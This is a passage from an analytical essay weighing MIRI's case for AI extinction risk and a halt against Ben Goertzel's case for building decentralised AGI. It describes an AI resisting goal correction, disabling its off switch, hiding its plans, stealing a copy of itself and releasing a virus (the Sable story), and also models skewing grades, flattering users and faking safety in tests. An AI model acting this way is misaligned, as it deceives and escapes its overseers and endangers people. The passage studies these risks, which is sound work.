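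Changing the AI's goals has the same problem. The AI would usually do worse at achieving its current goal if it started pursuing a different one, so it has a reason to resist correction. MIRI's researchers therefore doubt that developers could release a powerful AI with roughly the right goals and improve those goals later.

The main complaint in *Book Review*, published in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, is that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. They answer that they use "want" only to describe behaviour, as people do when they say a chess program wants to protect its queen, and that training a mind to succeed trains it to want in this sense. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the complaint. Stockfish never tries to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because it considers only moves on the board. MIRI's argument requires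 an AI that makes plans about the whole world, including its own place in it.

The *Changing Lanes* reviewer later added some evidence against his own complaint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished". About 74 per cent of the grades were positive, compared with only 3 per cent when the punishment was attached to positive grades instead. The models apparently changed their grades to spare the author, although nobody had asked them to care about that. This is a fairly human motive, so the result is better evidence for MIRI's claim that AIs will have goals than for its claim that those goals will be alien.

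### Why the goals would be wrong

In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligence would discover whatever moral truths exist and act on them. MIRI now rejects that hope because of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, argues that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that for any reason to think a mind must work in one way, there is a possible mind that works differently.

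Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains a stronger version of the thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens offer you a fortune to make as many paper clips as possible. You could work out how to do it without caring about paper clips. A mind that valued paper clips for their own sake could use the same reasoning, so it need not be any stupider or more confused than you are. It could also understand human morality, just as you can understand the rules of a religion you don't follow.

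The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people worried about AI of inferring from this that one is likely. The criticism is fair, because the thesis shows only that intelligent machines aren't guaranteed to be good. MIRI's argument that such a superintelligence is likely relies on how developers make AI.

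Developers grow modern AI through training rather than designing its behaviour. They arrange billions of numbers in a repeating mathematical structure, then run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes a goal into the system or can identify one from the numbers afterwards. Jakub Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but hardly know how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

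This kind of training rewards an AI for what it does, regardless of why. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An assistant that cares about honesty and one that cares about pleasing its testers will both tell the truth while the testers are checking. MIRI compares this to training a tiger. The trainer has taught the tiger to associate certain acts with the whip, but not to care whether he lives, and a slightly cleverer tiger would realise that killing him also gets rid of the whip.

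Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want sweet food, sex and status. These desires served reproduction well enough until people invented junk food and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training will miss its target in a similar way, and that this will become obvious only when an AI has options it never had in training.

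Their example is Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, which they call unrealistically simple, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat happily all day. With a small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and has no use for people. With another, strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids affect people, so it fills the future with those strings.

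MIRI distinguishes between two problems, which researchers call outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment, the older concern, is choosing the right goal for an AI, which is hard because human values are complex. People care about freedom, friendship, fairness, variety and many other things, often without being able to say how much. Even a developer who could give an AI any goal would have to choose one that included everything important, because a powerful AI would sacrifice anything the goal left out to get more of what it included. Inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system, and MIRI's researchers consider it the more basic problem. They think developers don't yet have a reliable way to make a superintelligence pursue even a foolish goal.

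Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers, whereas people who train AI can stop, examine the system, invent new tests and change the method. They also have customers and laws to satisfy. Collier adds that today's AIs learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and that their misbehaviour has rarely been alien. For instance, they flatter users, which keeps those users coming back. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but its jealousy was familiar from humans, and developers have since made such outbursts very rare. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he still expected programmers to write AI by hand. In her view, the claim that AI is "grown" therefore can't be what really persuades him.

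Her last point about Yudkowsky is a good one, but two independent arguments can support the same conclusion. The point about human writing is a stronger objection. A system that has learned from billions of human sentences isn't a random pick from the range of possible minds, so the size of that range is little evidence about its goals. Soares's best answer is about the training that follows this reading. He told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that AIs learn tendencies rather than follow instructions. When developers train them on hundreds of millions of hard problems, they pick up whatever habits help, including cheating and accumulating resources. If so, the outcome depends on how much of the human influence survives that training, and arguments from evolution or the range of possible minds can't settle that.

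### How a harmless goal could kill people

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an AI the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Omohundro made this argument at the 2007 summit, and MIRI's researchers took it up in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). They wrote that "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources", including resources that people are using, though they saw no reason for a machine to inherit a human lust for power.

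*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk given at Google, uses filling a cauldron as an example. Suppose a superintelligent AI scores 1 if the cauldron is full at the end of the year and 0 if it isn't, and chooses the plan most likely to score 1.

Pouring in some water gives the AI a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. The other 5 per cent covers leaks, evaporation, drought and interference, including a 2 per cent chance that somebody switches the AI off. Disabling the off switch raises the chance of success to 97 per cent, and adding a reservoir, spare pumps and a private power station raises it to 99 per cent. Taking all the water and electricity in the region might raise it to 99.9 per cent. That last gain is less than one point, but nothing in the AI's score counts against it, so the AI prefers the plan that takes everything. The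 people who live there need the same water and will try to get it back, which makes them a threat to the cauldron.

The AI never wants to hurt anyone. A human servant would stop when the cauldron was full because he also cares about the neighbours, his evening and not looking ridiculous. Developers could try to add those concerns to the score, but they would again have to list everything that matters to people. The example assumes an AI that pushes one score as high as it will go. Many trained systems may turn out to be less single-minded, which would weaken the conclusion a good deal.

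MIRI's researchers describe three ways a superintelligence could cause human extinction. It might use the air, water, sunlight and food that people depend on. It might kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might kill them by accident, because factories that copy themselves could produce enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

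MIRI rejects the argument, made by some optimists, that an AI would keep people around to work because even a superior party gains from trade under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. The reply is sound, because Ricardo's law shows only that some mutually useful exchange exists, not that the weaker side will earn enough to eat or that the stronger side will trade when it could take what it wants.

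To explain how an AI could defeat humanity, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell the story of Sable, an AI that hides its plans from the company that made it, steals a copy of itself and raises money by hacking. It then releases a virus that gives people cancer. People desperate for cures give Sable more and more computing power, until it no longer needs them.

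Kraus finds several possible defences in the story. Developers could take it seriously when an AI starts thinking in a language they can't follow. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could screen what they make, and cheap AIs could watch the expensive ones. Billions of other capable AIs might also exist by then and oppose the attacker. The authors reply in their supplement that nobody would know how to steer those AIs either, so they might side with each other. MIRI concedes that thinking ten thousand times faster doesn't mean inventing things ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time. But it expects a superintelligence to need few experiments, just as designers of space probes need few, and to prepare several attacks, only one of which has to work.

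Kraus's defences would greatly hinder an AI that was only somewhat cleverer than people, but would do little against one as far ahead as MIRI imagines. Their usefulness therefore depends on which kind arrives first and how long people have before the other arrives.

### One attempt, fast or slow

Collier thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities and that they hardly defend this assumption. They say humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She argues that if AI improves steadily, people will get many tries, because each system will resemble the one before it and people can learn from earlier failures.

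In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), Max Harms, who works at MIRI, denies that the argument needs a jump. He points out that the authors deliberately wrote the story so that Sable can't improve itself much until after it has beaten humanity. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for the Earth. People already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it would help, but if they had time for only one attempt to deflect the asteroid, a mistake would still kill everyone. In the comments, Collier agreed that she had gone too far in saying that everything depended on an intelligence explosion, but she still held that the story makes sense only if the first dangerous AI is radically different from earlier ones.

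Commenters on *The Problem* argued about the same point using the analogy of a city raising a dragon. MIRI's side replied that the city will one day face a dragon strong enough to burn it down, with experience only of a smaller one, whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow. Suppose two dozen things change between an AI that can't take over and one that can. Researchers might see early signs of twelve and think of another six in advance, which leaves six they haven't prepared for.

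The critic answered that new conditions don't always cause failure. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods will fail when an AI becomes strong enough to take over, the critic argued, MIRI has to explain why that change would break them. The critic accepted one possible reason, which is that an AI deliberately waiting for its chance will behave well in every test until then.

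Harms is right that people get only one first try at superintelligence, but how likely they are to fail depends mostly on whether they can catch weaker AIs pretending to be safe. Years of slow progress would help a great deal if they can, but may otherwise only make everyone more confident.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by a critic who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, uses this to criticise the book's title. The critic is very sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But by the time anyone can build superintelligence, researchers may have spent years with powerful AI and seen it misbehave in ways that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that this won't change the outcome, but in the critic's view they say almost nothing about why. The critic still recommends the book as the best explanation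 of the basic risk for general readers.

### The proposed halt, and Soares's odds

MIRI wants governments to start by building an "off switch" for advanced AI. They would find out who is developing it and where the chips are, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how. Building the switch would not commit anyone to a ban, and it would also help in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading masses of false information during an epidemic.

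Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that bans progress towards superintelligence, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. It would also ban research into training powerful AI with fewer chips, since a limit on hardware stops working once people need less of it. This ban would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because research is harder for inspectors to detect than chips. As a last resort, the countries in the treaty would bomb a data centre in a country that refused to comply, even under threat of nuclear retaliation.

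Collier reports that more mainstream safety organisations think such rules could not be put into practice, and would wreck the world economy if they could. Harms asks how the rules would cause that damage. Eight of these chips cost over $200,000, so hardly anyone keeps that many at home. People could go on using the AI they already have, and Yudkowsky and Soares would allow exceptions for medical AI under supervision. Harms is persuasive about ordinary users, but AI companies and their investors have paid for growth that a halt would prevent, and they would fight it.

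Alexander doesn't doubt that the major powers could enforce a ban if they all agreed to one, as they have with other weapons. He wishes more of the book covered how to get them to agree. Soares has since proposed a narrower agreement between the United States and China. He told Exame that training a leading AI takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and that the two countries should treat those chips like the material for nuclear bombs, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks this would be enough to keep any company or third country from reaching superintelligence alone. He doesn't expect to have decades to negotiate it, but notes that governments often reach agreements quickly in a crisis.

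Some of MIRI's critics would support the monitoring without the ban. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill says there is perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger explosion in AI software than he expects. He favours government monitoring of computing power because it gives society more options.

In an interview published on 21 October 2026, Soares put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, he hasn't paid into his retirement account for ten years. His figure is lower than the "upward of 90%" from MIRI's research leaders, but the two are compatible because theirs has no deadline and assumes that governments do not respond aggressively. His has to allow for the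 chance that governments act or that superintelligence takes longer than ten years.

Soares also says he doesn't think extinction is inevitable. He told Exame to read the book's title as a warning, like telling passengers on a bus that they will die if it goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, but it makes sense to stop before working out the odds. On this reading, the case for a halt doesn't require a chance of extinction anywhere near 90 per cent, since most passengers would want to stop if there were a 10 per cent chance of going over. But it does require stopping to be fairly safe, and Goertzel, among others, thinks stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

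## Why does Ben Goertzel's network think building AGI is safer than stopping?

Goertzel thinks humanity is already in danger without AGI. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, he said that he took up AI out of curiosity and came to believe that beneficial superintelligence may be the only thing that can stop people from destroying themselves. He argued similarly in his 2010 post on the Scary Idea that people were developing nanotechnology, biotechnology and other dangerous tools whatever anyone said, and he suspected that unaided human minds couldn't manage them. Meanwhile, many people die every day, some from diseases that an AGI could help cure.

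Yudkowsky reasoned in much the same way in 2000, but later decided that AGI itself was the bigger danger. Goertzel has heard arguments for that conclusion for about twenty years without accepting it.

### Goertzel's organisations

In 2005 Goertzel edited the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky. Goertzel says the book popularised the term. He has organised a yearly AGI research conference since 2006, and the AGI Society, which he also leads, now runs it. His company Novamente supplied the original software for OpenCog and, together with the Singularity Institute, funded its launch. He was the institute's director of research in those years, but he wrote in the 2010 post, which IEET carried, that OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

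SingularityNET, the network he leads, lets people develop and run AI services without a central owner. He is building Hyperon, the current version of his AGI design, with colleagues there and at the company TrueAGI. In 2024 he started a series of conferences on Beneficial General Intelligence (BGI), which met in Panama City that year and planned its 2025 meeting for Istanbul.

These organisations would gain if people built AGI, and would gain most if they built it Goertzel's way. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260* introduces him as chief executive of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance), in a conversation about merging cryptocurrency projects. The alliance has its own token, which would presumably be worth more if many developers used the network. Goertzel admits to having a "horse in the AGI race", so his claims about his own projects need careful checking. His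 financial interest in tokens can't explain his opinion of the Scary Idea, since he published it seven years before SingularityNET existed, but he already had an AGI company and an AGI project to defend.

### The four premises

Goertzel wrote the 2010 post because commenters on his blog kept telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One said that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely sure it was safe was committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied, half joking, that people who refused to build a beneficial AGI were killing his grandmother.

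Since he couldn't find a clear argument for the Scary Idea, he put one together himself from what the institute's supporters had told him. It had four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose its respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
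- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. He found the first premise plausible, though he wondered, without being sure either way, whether great intelligence might bring a feeling of connection with other beings.

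Goertzel mostly rejected the second claim. He considered human values fairly robust because they have changed over history and already take many forms. This answers a slightly different worry from the institute's, since those changes all took place among people with human brains. The institute also feared that programmers would leave out something important when they gave values to a machine, and there is no historical test of that.

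On the third premise, he thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. He didn't expect one until some AGI had very obviously shown the intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he thought progress to that point would be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on the fourth premise. He thought the chance of a good outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early ones.

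Most of these answers amount to "I don't know". That is enough to reject the claim that disaster is highly likely, and Goertzel was right that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. But this uncertainty doesn't show that disaster is unlikely. To justify building AGI, he also needs his separate argument that the world is dangerous without it.

Goertzel was more worried that nasty people would use early AGIs for destruction, or would rush to build a superhuman AGI that then did terrible things of its own accord. He insisted that this was different from the Scary Idea. The second scenario sounds rather similar, but he blames the builders' haste and doesn't think the result is nearly certain.

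### Proof, or learning by building

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof applies to a mathematical description of a machine, but the machine runs on physical hardware, and physicists have revised the laws of physics before. Nobody has defined "safe" or "friendly" precisely enough to prove anything about them. He also suspected that a highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power will always be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals however much it changed itself, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He still claimed it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public.

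Goertzel was probably right that nobody can prove an AGI is safe, since MIRI's years of mathematical work never produced such a proof. But the lack of proof can support either accepting a lower standard, as Goertzel proposes, or refusing to build AGI, as MIRI now proposes.

His alternative was to learn by building, starting with early AGIs in modest roles, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters, scientists' helpers and robot butlers. Researchers would study how these systems think and how ethically they behave, and develop a theory to fit the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pausing because of the risks, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

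Building early systems and learning from them is roughly how engineers approach most new technologies. It works if the early systems can't do irreparable harm and if their behaviour is a good guide to how later ones will behave. MIRI denies that it is a good guide, because an early system might only be pretending to be safe.

The plan's last step is also a problem. Goertzel wrote in the same post that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right, the experiments can't lead to a pause, whatever they show. That makes his approach much less safe than it would be if people could still act on bad results.

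### The institute's reply

By 2012 Goertzel wanted the institute to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. In his dialogue with Goertzel, Muehlhauser came close to admitting this. He said that people at the institute commonly held the view, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to work through the arguments and then write up those for whatever he still believed.

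Goertzel gave an example of the answer he usually got when he asked why AGI would be so dangerous. In 2010 Anna Salamon, who later wrote a paper with Muehlhauser for the institute, gave a guest lecture to a class that Goertzel and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would have practically no chance of being friendly.

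Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way and make it part of society. Salamon then fell back on arguing that there was still some risk, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had the same conversation with several other people from the institute.

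If Goertzel remembered these conversations correctly, he had a right to be annoyed, because "there is some risk" is a reason for care but doesn't support "almost sure". Muehlhauser sympathised, also on the condition that Goertzel's memory was accurate. Goertzel also said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably be destructive. MIRI has since published many arguments, but he is still building because he thinks they are bad.

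One LessWrong reader tried to supply the missing argument in the comments. The reader argued that a hard takeoff would make an AI enormously powerful, and that the AI would make its goals permanent once it understood itself well enough. Any goals that were not exactly right would lead to horrible results, and no AI would arrive at the right ones unless somebody programmed them in precisely. Another reader replied that the last three of these four claims had little technical support.

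When someone pointed out that Goertzel wasn't working on random AIs, the first reader answered that in that case Goertzel was working on Friendly AI himself, and the only question was whether his methods would succeed. This is a fair description of the dispute, but it makes the dispute much harder to settle by argument alone, because the answer depends on the details of a system that Goertzel estimated was about half implemented at the time.

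Some readers also lost patience with Goertzel because he said in the dialogue that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real. One reader wondered whether to trust his views on AI less. Perhaps that reader should, but Goertzel's opinion of the paranormal is irrelevant to whether anybody plans to build a random mind.

### Mickey Mouse and goals that drift

Muehlhauser and Goertzel made more progress when they discussed a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser didn't know what that meant. Both of them were defining intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and by that definition a machine that was excellent at achieving this one would be very intelligent.

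Goertzel admitted he couldn't define a stupid goal rigorously, but he suggested why a superintelligence might not keep one. Working out every action from an explicit goal takes a lot of computing, so any real mind probably runs partly on processes its stated goals don't control. As a superintelligence dealt with the world, it would tend to drift away from some goals and towards others. He thought it would be very unlikely to end up wanting Mickey Mouses.

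This is plausible, and it is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would pursue one fixed aim for ever, but it isn't very reassuring. A mind that gives up a Mickey Mouse goal won't necessarily come to care about human welfare, and if it can lose a silly goal, it can also lose the kind ones its makers gave it. Goertzel seems to see the problem, because he is designing Hyperon's goals to survive repeated self-modification. He therefore needs such a mind to keep good goals easily but struggle to keep stupid ones, and in 2012 he had only an intuition that it would.

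They also disagreed about Omohundro's claim that AIs will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Goertzel thought the claim depended on competition. It might hold for separate AIs fighting over resources, but it seemed to fail for a mindplex, his term for a network of minds that are less individual than people. A LessWrong reader answered that competition isn't necessary, since any AI with a goal can work out that a smarter version of itself would be better at achieving it. The reader seems right about AIs that reason about their own goals. Goertzel still has a point about conflict inside a network, because minds that share a goal have less reason to fight one another.

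### Multiplying the steps

Goertzel summarises the argument for the Scary Idea as a chain in which one bad thing will probably happen and then probably lead to another. Such a chain can be strong or weak. It might have three steps: an AGI that nobody has proved safe goes through a hard takeoff; if it does, it ends up with values that clash with human ones; and if that happens, it gets rid of people.

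Someone who thinks each of the three steps is 90 per cent likely, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole chain about 73 per cent, while someone who gives each step 40 per cent should give it about 6 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and Goertzel wouldn't put odds on a hard takeoff. But they help explain how people who had known each other for years could find the same argument either nearly conclusive or rather far-fetched.

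Yudkowsky and Soares object that multiplying the probabilities of stages in this way tends to give too low an answer. The first of two mistakes they have in mind is treating an optional step as necessary. The 6 per cent estimate assumes that nothing can go wrong without a hard takeoff. If a slower takeoff, which the same person must consider 60 per cent likely, has even a 20 per cent chance of ending in extinction, the total rises to about 18 per cent.

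The second mistake is to judge a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have already happened. Someone who had just watched an AGI quickly surpass humanity and turn out to have the wrong values would probably put the chance of it getting rid of people above 40 per cent. Raising that last step alone to 90 per cent increases the overall probability from about 6 per cent to about 14.

Multiplication itself is a sound method, and good forecasters use it all the time. The objection gives sceptics two things to check, but it doesn't show that the true figure is high or whether a given risk is worth taking, which depends on what happens if people don't build AGI.

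Goertzel's argument depends on a comparison he doesn't make in the post, between building AGI now and building it later. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance per century that people will destroy themselves by other means, and that a good AGI would remove this danger. An 18 per cent risk from AGI might then look better than never building it. But the chance of people destroying themselves by other means during a ten-year delay would be only about 3.5 per cent. If researchers could use those ten years to reduce the risk from AGI from 18 per cent to 10, waiting would be safer, although the people who died of curable diseases in the meantime would still count against it. The choice therefore depends on how much safer a delay would make AGI and whether anyone can enforce the delay, and Goertzel is pessimistic about enforcement.

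### Mind children and compassion

Goertzel repeated the point about random minds in his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He expects people to create "mind children" that start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This answers the argument he heard at Rutgers better than it answers their book, because MIRI now argues mainly from what training does to an AI, and much less from how wide the range of possible minds is.

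Goertzel could also say that the book's argument applies only to AI built with anything like current technology, and so not to his kind. Hyperon combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that evolve by trial and selection, and he doubts that language models can reach AGI just by getting bigger. One commenter under his essay agreed with the book that neural networks can't be made safe enough, but still hoped for AGI by another route. However, Hyperon contains neural networks, and Yudkowsky also feared hand-written AI.

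Goertzel argues in the essay that intelligence and compassion tend to rise together. Mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans, who are more intelligent still, can feel for creatures very unlike themselves. He grants that the orthogonality thesis holds in theory, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values.

Animals are weak evidence that greater intelligence brings greater kindness. Mammals have to feed and protect their young, which probably explains much of their warmth, and an AI has no such history. A reader of the 2012 dialogue noted that humans are friendlier than chimpanzees but less friendly than bonobos, and saw no connection between intelligence and niceness across species. Humans also raise and kill other mammals in enormous numbers, although they are intelligent enough to know that the animals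 suffer.

His other evidence is that developers can use training to influence how language models behave. This is an encouraging sign that machines can learn values. But it fits poorly with the claim that values come with intelligence, because trainers who can push a model's values in a good direction can presumably also push them in a bad one.

Goertzel was more cautious in the debate with Shapira. He called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading", but also said he hadn't quite managed to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably converge on compassion.

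Much therefore depends on how an AGI is raised. In 2012 he expected a finished OpenCog to resemble a childlike idiot savant, which people would have to educate by working with it. In his 2025 essay he still calls raising these mind children well the most important task. A commenter who agreed with him conceded that nobody can be completely sure a well-raised AGI won't become a psychopath, just as parents can't be sure about a child. The comparison is less comforting than the commenter intended, because societies survive many psychopaths but might not survive one vastly more intelligent than everybody else.

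### Seven conditions for a safe network

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel relies much less on compassion. He criticises the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton for hoping to give superintelligence maternal instincts, which Goertzel considers the hardest possible version of the problem. He asks instead for "acatastrophe", meaning that AI never destroys humanity or does it terrible harm, whatever else the AI may value. Ordinary human values are neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this standard, since an AI with very strange tastes could meet it and many tyrants with ordinary human values have not.

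This distinction is useful because people often write as if an AI had to share every human value to be safe. But aiming only for an AI that leaves people unharmed doesn't answer MIRI's more basic objection that developers can't reliably give a superintelligence any goal, even a foolish one.

Goertzel proposes controlling the conditions around the AI. He lists seven "hinges" that he thinks determine whether open or closed development is safer. He argues that Hyperon does well on each when it runs on ASI Chain, a blockchain his colleagues are building to connect many computers without a central controller.

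| Hinge | The question it asks | What Goertzel claims for his design |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can watch and limit? | No, it can run on ordinary computers in many places |
| Observability | Can people tell what the AI is doing and whether it has rewritten itself? | They can read its chains of reasoning and the programs it evolves |
| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed up slowly or suddenly? | Nobody knows, but people can follow small, readable changes |
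| Forkability | Can someone copy the AI and run it alone for their own purposes? | They can copy the code but not the living network |
| Lead-scaling | Does the shared network stay ahead of breakaway copies? | Yes, because it improves faster as more people join |
| Offence and defence | Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more? | Many independent watchers make defence faster, but can't recall a released virus |
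| Stewardship | Do the people in charge mean well, and are they competent? | Limits on collective power and votes weighted by reputation keep control broad |

Goertzel doesn't claim that openness is always safe. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train away the safety behaviour and run the result. He thinks his network avoids this because most of its intelligence lies in what the participants share, including a constantly updated model of the world. A stolen copy would stop receiving updates and fall further behind every week.

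Goertzel acknowledges three weaknesses in this approach. A group that wants to make a biological weapon needs only an AI that is good enough at biology, even if others have better ones, and he imagines terrorists managing with one a tenth as intelligent as the main network. A state could rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself. The richest participants could also take control of the network's government, a problem he says his team hasn't solved. He has promised a technical solution to the first two problems that uses cryptography to make the network hard to copy.

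Goertzel's best point is that a system whose reasoning people can read would be a real improvement on one whose goals they have to guess from its behaviour. But readable steps help only if someone can follow enough of them, which gets harder as the system grows, and the neural networks inside Hyperon are as hard to read as any others. Hyperon also hasn't yet shown that it can compete with large language models, though Goertzel says he is increasingly optimistic that his team will soon beat them in important practical ways.

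Even if each of the seven conditions had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all seven would hold only about 48 per cent of the time. Goertzel could fairly borrow Yudkowsky's objection and reply that the network might survive without all seven. He claims only that the network is safer than a secretive company or the uncontrolled use of published models, and he doesn't say how safe it is.

If AGI needs enormous data centres, governments can find them, so a halt is at least possible. Goertzel argues that a halt can't work because Hyperon will make those data centres unnecessary. But that will happen only if he and his colleagues succeed, so until then his argument depends partly on a technology he could choose not to build. Somebody else might find a method that needs less computing power first, which is why MIRI wants to ban research into such methods as well. In 2010 Goertzel listed a pause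 among the things humanity might choose after studying its early AGIs, but a working Hyperon, spread over ordinary computers around the world, would remove that option.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Goertzel also objects to slowdowns because of who would end up controlling AGI. He warned in 2025 that frightening people about AGI would either drive the work underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or let a small elite take it over through regulation. He thinks AGI in the hands of a few narrow or incompetent people is much more dangerous than AGI that many people build in the open.

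His 2026 essay applies this to two companies. Anthropic had proposed keeping the option to slow or pause frontier AI, with a way for laboratories in several countries to check that the others had stopped, and compared this to nuclear arms control. Goertzel replied that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, don't bring their owners great economic benefits. He argued that a rich country with the strongest army would be asking poorer ones to give up something that was making them wealthier and safer.

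OpenAI had proposed that the United States stay in the lead and make sure defences improve faster than attacks. Goertzel answered that anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its defensive behaviour, and that the customer, possibly an army, decides how to use the model. He also expected the same abilities to reach everyone else within months.

These are good objections, but the charge of favouring a few firms applies to some slowdowns much more than others. Rules that require costly audits from every developer would help large companies, which can afford them. The halt MIRI wants would badly hurt those companies and would also end Goertzel's own research.

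Goertzel also worries about the years between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. He expects rich countries to pay some kind of basic income to people who lose their jobs to machines, but asks who will pay for one in the Central African Republic. In 2025 he feared that mass unemployment would lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and that an early AGI would develop amid them. This is a serious worry, but it seems like a reason to go more slowly, unless speed would make the dangerous period much shorter.

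In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to pace their progress. Two days later, Goertzel published a reply, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). He conceded that much of what Amodei and others were saying was reasonable, including that developers were working without adequate care and that the risks were real. But he thought sincere worry had got mixed up with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism.

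Amodei had offered the sort of evidence Goertzel's 2010 plan was meant to collect. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he pointed to early signs of AI improving itself and to the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted an extra year or two to work on alignment, and said that pacing did not mean halting training. His proposal was much milder than the pause Goertzel had once listed as an option.

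Goertzel's reply draws on his theory of evil, which borrows from work on open-ended intelligence by David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas. In this theory, every mind has to balance two partly conflicting drives: individuation, the drive to keep its own boundaries and identity, and self-transcendence, the drive to become more than it has been. Evil results when either drive is too strong or too weak. Too much individuation makes a mind's boundaries rigid and confining, while too little dissolves them. Too much self-transcendence leads to grandiosity, and too little leads to stagnation.

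On this theory, pressure can turn people, companies, nations and AI systems evil, and Goertzel says this has happened to him more than once. He adds that evolution left people torn between looking after themselves and serving their group, that civilisation made the conflict worse, and that people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives and how well they manage the conflict. Amodei could therefore believe every word of his essay and still be serving his company's interests.

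If the theory is right, it is unwise to give a good company or country control of AGI, because that control may change it. This supports Goertzel's preference for spreading power. But a theory that everyone has mixed motives can't show that Amodei is wrong about the risks, and it applies equally to Goertzel, whose network has a token. Goertzel also says that struggling with others over limited resources is what usually pushes a mind out of balance. This is a problem for his network, because its design includes a marketplace of AI agents and a voting system in which the richest participants may try to buy control.

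## How do Ray Kurzweil and Singularity University weigh promise against danger?

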